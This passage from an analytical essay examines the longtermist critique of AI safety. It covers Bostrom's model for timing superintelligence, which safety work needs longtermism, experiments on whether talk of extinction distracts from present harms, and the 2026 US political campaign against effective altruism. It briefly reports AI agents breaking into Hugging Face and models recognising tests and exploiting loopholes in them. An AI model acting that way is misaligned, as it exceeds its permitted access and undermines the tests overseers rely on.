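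Longtermists would also rank dangers differently from a government that cared only about its present citizens. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. Such a government would therefore give nuclear war a higher priority than longtermists would. It would spend little on refuges, since they could hold only a tiny part of the population.

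A present-focused donor has less reason to pay for slow, permanent improvements. Alexander gives the example of research that raises economic growth by 0.01 percent a year. It would make people only about 1 percent richer after a century, but about 10 percent richer after a thousand years.

In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill gave another example, in which engineers might solve the problem of controlling AI and someone might then use the AI to make bad values permanent. People now alive would suffer under such a tyranny for the rest of their lives, about 40 years on average, which is reason enough to resist it. A longtermist also counts everyone who would live under it for the next million years, and so would give up far more to prevent it.

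A calculation limited to people now alive leaves out conscious machines, which make up most of the population in the largest longtermist estimates. But concern for such machines need not depend on the far future. If companies built machines in the next decade that could suffer, someone who objects to cruelty to animals could object to mistreating the machines for the same reason.

MacAskill also warned that people who care only about the present might not keep favoring caution. Once they heard how much AI could do for them, some might decide the benefits were worth the risk and want AI sooner. Bostrom has since worked out that argument in detail.

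### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that safety matters so much more than speed that even a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks what would be best for people alive today and reaches a very different answer. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

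His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, new medicine will keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

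(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If the new medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. The next table, with figures from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the delay that maximises the expected remaining years of life for people now alive. This delay depends on the initial risk and on how fast safety work reduces that risk.

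| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs the deaths that happen in the meantime. In the model, the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

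(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent a year. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year (*r* is about 0.105), the formula says to launch once it reaches 18.6 percent. From 20 percent, that takes only eight months.

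But people do not die at a constant rate. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the rate in the model. With 0.8 percent in the formula, launch should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent, and the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages. In cases like this one, much of the reason to hurry comes from the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

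In another of Bostrom's refinements, people value each year 3 percent less than the one before. The eight-month delay then becomes 2.6 years, and at a 50 percent risk that never falls, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. Tests during the pause would help, provided the people in charge launch early if the system passes and wait if it fails.

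Jones (2025) considers a similar gamble in a set of slides, in which AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but might kill everyone at the start. Someone with a fairly high tolerance for risk would accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. More cautious people would accept 2 percent or less, because extra wealth adds little to an already comfortable life. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25 percent. The case for haste therefore depends mainly on what AI would do for medicine, and it is much weaker for a reader who doubts that superintelligence would soon cure ageing.

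The best launch date also differs from person to person, because people who are old or sick gain the most from an early launch, while the young have more time to wait for a safer one. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors should accept even more. This difference is a reason not to leave the decision to the people building the system.

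In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the push for haste abhorrent. He points out that Bostrom leaves out people's concern for future generations and says nothing about consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but an AI company would be deciding for eight billion people, and Häggström thinks a solid majority of them should agree first. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that concern only for existing people is the correct view, and that he considers it one part of a more plausible view. Against this kind of defence, Häggström argues that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this part first.

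The objection about consent is the most important because it requires no view about the far future. A person can believe that an early launch would lengthen the average life and still deny that anyone may risk other people's lives without their consent. But this is an argument for asking people, and a majority might one day accept the risk.

Longtermism therefore greatly affects how long humanity should wait, and it mostly favours caution. Without it, a delay of several years can still make sense if the risk is substantial and safety research is making progress, but a delay of centuries is very hard to justify by its benefits to people alive now. This is a problem for critics who blame longtermism for the race to build AGI. Torres, who would halt AI research, perhaps permanently, needs other grounds, such as the right not to be put at risk or doubts about the promised cures.

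### Which safety work depends on longtermism

Much AI safety work addresses harms that are already happening or could happen within a few years. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes criminals using AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, and state-linked groups using it in cyberattacks. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The table sorts the main kinds of work by whether their justification needs longtermism.

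| Kind of work | Benefit to people now alive | Does the case need longtermism? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies and governments learn from accidents and break-ins | No |
| Evaluations, or tests for dangerous abilities | Developers can find a danger before they release a model | No |
| Safeguards against misuse | Fewer people can use AI for cyberattacks or weapons | No |
| Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside | Researchers may find hidden faults or aims | No, if it gives results within a few decades |
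| A pause of months or a few years | Researchers gain time to test and repair a system | Usually not |
| A pause of centuries | Little, if AI would bring better medicine | Yes, unless it rests on consent or rights |
| Preventing a permanent AI-backed tyranny | People keep their freedom | Only to justify very large sacrifices |
| Refuges for rebuilding civilisation | A few people survive | Largely |

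Incident reporting has the simplest justification. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other companies had an immediate interest in knowing how they did it, whatever those companies thought about extinction risk. A reporting rule would be useful even if AI never became much more capable than it is now.

Evaluations need more care, because a test is valuable only if it finds real dangers and someone acts on the result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now recognise tests more often and exploit loopholes in them. A company that relied on a poor test might release a dangerous model with more confidence than if it had run no test. That is a reason to improve the tests, and it applies equally to people worried about next year's cyberattacks and people worried about the next million years.

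Interpretability research may take longer to become useful. If researchers learn to recognise deception inside a model within ten years, people now alive will benefit, but if the work takes a century, it will mainly benefit people who have not yet been born. A funder who cares only about the present should therefore prefer methods that apply to the systems companies are building now, while a longtermist can also justify funding basic theory that may take generations to be useful.

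## How the critique has affected AI policy

AI safety work that protects people alive today could still do harm if it takes money, talent and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI systems are already hurting. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", made this objection, and *Big bang, low bar* replies to it. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords also thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe. Since 2023, opponents of AI regulation have used another part of the critique, the charge of ideology, for a different purpose.

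### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether people who read about extinction care less about the harms AI is causing now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

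Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran.

| Rating | Experiment 1 (3,000 people) | Experiment 2 (3,000) | Experiment 3 (4,800) |
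|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harm, the numbers for immediate harm would be negative. Only one of them is negative, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce that result. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, regardless of what they had read.

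These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but they can't show what happens inside a government. A participant could rate every danger highly, while an official with a small staff has to choose which to work on. Five headlines also have less influence than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not establish how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

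The US midterm elections of November 2026 provided some evidence from votes rather than surveys. After weeks of headlines about extinction, voters in ten states decided local questions about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. They backed new restrictions or rejected new projects in 44 of the 45 votes with complete counts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. Campaigners had talked mainly about noise, the environment and electricity bills. Fear of extinction didn't stop people from acting on harms close to home, though nobody knows how they would have voted without the headlines.

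Nobody has run a comparable test for funding. To show that AI safety grants take money away from AI ethics, a critic would need to know what the donors would have funded instead. Coefficient Giving might have bought more malaria nets rather than funding research on biased software. The critics' objection is stronger for public money and university posts, where the two fields are more likely to compete directly.

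### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about either field. About 45 percent of these contained only safety keywords, 46 percent only ethics keywords and 9 percent both.

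Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. In this network, 83 percent of collaborations linked researchers from the same community. They also counted how many pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by a chain of at most five collaborations. The share was 16.9 percent, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random.

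The division is real, but one of their more striking figures is weak evidence of it. They report that the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities, and conclude that contact depends on a few people. But the figure is still 86 percent when the community labels are assigned at random, so most of this concentration arises because a few researchers write papers with a great many others. Half of the authors in the network had also used keywords from both fields at least once, so many researchers have some familiarity with the other side's subject.

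The fact that safety and ethics researchers work separately doesn't show that one field takes resources from the other, and the similar numbers of papers aren't evidence that safety research has displaced ethics research. The separation can still do damage. Roytburg and Miller argue that each community gives policymakers an incomplete picture, and they cite UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics, which cover fairness well but not catastrophic risk. They also think the fields could use each other's methods. For example, interpretability tools built to find deception in a model could help auditors find the source of a biased decision.

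### Laws that serve both concerns

A single policy can address the concerns of both AI safety and AI ethics. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and it also requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report safety tests of very large models to the government, and directed federal agencies to act against discrimination by algorithms in areas such as housing. President Trump revoked both measures along with the rest of the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

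His administration's plans for new legislation would affect both groups again. In March 2026 it published a policy framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws. Smith (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* that the framework omits algorithmic bias, transparency and environmental damage. Depending on its wording, such a federal law could remove state rules on both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

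In other cases the two concerns compete. A law that covers only the most expensive models will miss many systems that harm people now, because even a simple program can do harm. Smith describes a widely used hospital algorithm that assigned Black patients half as much care as equally sick white patients. Safety advocates also often want companies to keep the inner workings of dangerous models secret, while researchers who look for bias want outsiders to be able to inspect them.

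Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the government announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is a clear case of an agency setting a concern aside, but longtermism is a poor explanation for it. The government wanted the institute to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, most of which threaten people today.

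### From a manifesto to a veto

Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known early use of the critique against regulation. In a June 2023 essay, he called worry about AI risk a cult and said its claims were unscientific because nobody could test them. That October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

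Andreessen's manifesto lists ideas he considers enemies of progress, including "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability". He therefore opposed both longtermists and the people who call longtermism a distraction. He also hoped that humanity would grow to 50 billion people or more and settle other planets. This vision, which people can use to argue for either speed or caution, is much like the one for which Torres criticises longtermists.

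The argument reached the California legislature in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

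Some opponents in the technology industry dismissed SB 1047 as the work of "doomers" and effective altruists. The political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, and the centre had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Critics also pointed out that Hendrycks had helped found a company that sold AI safety services and might gain from the bill. He gave up his shares, which removed that conflict of interest, but no similar step could remove an objection to his beliefs. Neither objection shows whether a company should have to write a safety plan.

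Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised systems might be just as dangerous. He didn't call the bill's supporters ideologues. His objection resembles the AI ethics complaint about expensive models, and supporters could answer it by adding rules for other systems. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The charge of ideology may have helped to defeat SB 1047, but heavy lobbying by the industry may have too, and the public record doesn't show how much each contributed.

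### The campaign of September 2026

The Trump administration turned the charge into a national slogan two years later, after Altman and Musk had backed Amodei's call for a slower pace. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks similarly spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to pressure the armed forces, according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026).

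Trump himself called the danger a hoax and compared it to climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes him calling those who warn about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, likened the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, as Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*.

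A memo that circulated in the White House later that month stated the longtermist part of the charge most directly. Its author complained that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The news agency AFP described the memo as a White House memo, but Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, report that a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work at the White House wrote it.

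The memo named Amodei and his sister among the people who built the effective altruist network, and described their family and business ties as "The Anthropic knot". It also listed views likely to offend conservatives, such as support for abortion and civil rights for digital minds, without showing that Amodei held them. Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company was also critical, telling Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists said about AI safety was "bullshit".

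Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, used the attention to explain the movement. He told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He added that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health had received much more of the money for many years. Robinson's reply corrects the impression that effective altruism is only about AI, but it doesn't address whether the warnings about AI are true. Singer first took the Defense Department's post for satire, and asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

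### Public concern

Worry that AI could destroy humanity is common, although the memo's author wanted to present effective altruists as a fringe group. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. Together, these groups made up 63 percent of all respondents, about 70 percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of those who had voted for Trump. Among all respondents, 48 percent supported a pause in AI development and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Among Trump voters, 44 percent supported a pause and 40 percent opposed it.

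Such answers depend on how the question is worded. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its own poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while only 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down.

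These polls make it hard to dismiss the fear as limited to one movement. They don't show that the public is right about the danger, since few respondents had studied it.

Forlini suggests that hostility to AI has grown since the administration began its campaign, and cites the Politico poll. But Public First collected the poll's answers in the same few days that the Defense Department posted its slogan, so the poll can't measure the campaign's effect. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share little changed since March. Researchers could measure the slogan's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' answers, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines.

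### A shared target and opposite policies

Trump's officials and Torres both describe effective altruism as cult-like and dangerous, and both object to putting hypothetical future people ahead of the living. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, an article in a right-wing newsletter, calls the movement a "secular cult" and compares Singer's views to eugenics, an accusation that Gebru and Torres also make against the TESCREAL movements. The resemblance doesn't mean that the officials got their arguments from these scholars, since "cult" is a common insult and Andreessen was using it in 2023.

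| Question | Torres and Gebru | Trump officials and their allies |
|---|---|---|
| Whom do effective altruists neglect? | People harmed by AI now, especially marginalised groups | American citizens and their families |
| Should the law limit biased AI? | Yes | No, Sacks calls such state laws "ideological meddling" |
| How fast should AI advance? | Torres would halt AI research, and Gebru wants systems with limited, well-defined purposes | Fast enough to stay ahead of China |
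| What is wrong with the AI companies? | They gather power and escape blame for harm | Some of them want to slow down |

The two sides disagree about what effective altruists do wrong. Torres objected that Beckstead's reasoning favoured lives in rich countries, while the memo's author objects that the movement favours foreigners. Torres might approve of donations to malaria charities in Africa for the same reason that the memo's author would object to them.

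Critics on the left have also attacked the administration. Smith accuses its officials of having their own ideology, in which technology is neutral, markets are fair and progress can't be stopped. She quotes Sacks's remark that trying to stop technology "is like ordering the tides to stop". The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* describes the quarrel as one between effective altruists and the "techno-fascist right", and argues that effective altruism has helped rich people excuse their wealth. Torres and Gebru aren't responsible for everyone who borrows or reinvents their vocabulary, but they have a practical reason to distinguish their objection from the officials', because a successful campaign against AI safety could also defeat rules they want.

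### What the label does to an argument about risk

Officials have an argument for speed whose merits don't depend on whether Amodei is an effective altruist. They say that if the United States slows down, China will take the lead. This deserves a serious answer, because a country that stopped alone might lose influence over how others build AI. Whether the argument is correct depends on how close Chinese companies are to American ones, whether the two governments could verify an agreement, and how dangerous the next models would be.

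In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman interview podcast said about AI risk between April 2018 and March 2026. They found little support for another implication of the label, that people who warn about AI differ from everyone else mainly in their values. They used several language models to list the premises behind each conclusion and sort them into definitions, facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and value judgements. The study then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find where the reasoning diverged.

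The models classified the conclusions as contradictory in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs. On average, claims about causes made up 40 percent of the basic disagreements, forecasts 26 percent, facts 19 percent and values only 11 percent. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both think human extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover if those measures failed.

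Podcast guests aren't a fair sample of everyone in the debate, and some may keep their deeper motives to themselves. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists, rather than AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers. The choice between spending a limited budget on present or future harms may depend more on values than the question of whether AI could kill everyone does. Still, Trump's claim that robots will not take over is a forecast, so testing it requires examining AI systems and the efforts to control them.

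Labels can make AI policy harder to discuss. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts and causes may turn into conflicts of identity. Suppose a Republican senator supports a rule that AI companies must report break-ins by their agents. If voters see the rule as part of effective altruism, she may have to defend her loyalty to her party before she can discuss the rule. This hasn't yet happened on a large scale. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin lists Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republican senators leading efforts to act on AI. Wiblin works for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism, and wants strong AI laws.

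"Longtermist" usefully describes proposals that depend on longtermism, such as a delay of centuries or heavy spending on refuges, but it is misleading when officials apply it to safety tests or incident reports. Trump's own administration sees a need to prepare for some of AI's dangers. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, the president put Jay Clayton in charge of a White House Super Intelligence Force, whose duties include planning responses to threats that AI makes possible.

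### Who should decide

Insults aside, the critique raises a fair question about democracy, because a small number of unelected donors, company founders and researchers have had great influence over how governments understand AI. Senator Bernie Sanders made a broader version of this complaint at a forum in Washington in September, where the other main speaker was Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Sanders said the public had had "virtually no input" into the AI revolution and that a handful of the richest people in the world had made nearly all the decisions, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

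His complaint applies to donors who pay for AI safety fellows in Congress, but also to companies that pay for their own fellows and executives who choose how quickly to build more powerful systems. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trump's alternative is hardly more accountable. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which would leave the public dependent on one person's judgement between elections.

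Longtermists face a particular difficulty because anyone can claim to speak for future people, who can't vote, complain or confirm the claim. Longtermists can reasonably answer that somebody should consider people who can't vote. That is a reason to persuade present voters to protect future people, but it doesn't entitle a foundation or a company to act without those voters' consent.

Elected lawmakers could require every group that advises them on AI to disclose who funds it, and could fund public experts who don't depend on foundations or AI companies. They could take evidence from people who have lost a job or been refused a loan because of an algorithm, as well as from researchers who fear extinction. These steps would make it easier to see whose interests a proposal serves, though lawmakers would still have to judge whether the warnings were true.

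Even clear public support may not produce a law. Wiblin reports that the November elections gave the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can veto any AI bill, and Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

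People outside the United States can't vote for any of these lawmakers, but they will live with the results. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy countries treat existential risk as the greatest danger while overlooking suffering elsewhere. Its example is online misinformation in Kenya, which was already a problem before today's language models. Kenyans would also die if AI killed everyone, so they have as much reason as Americans to want a say in how much risk the companies may take.
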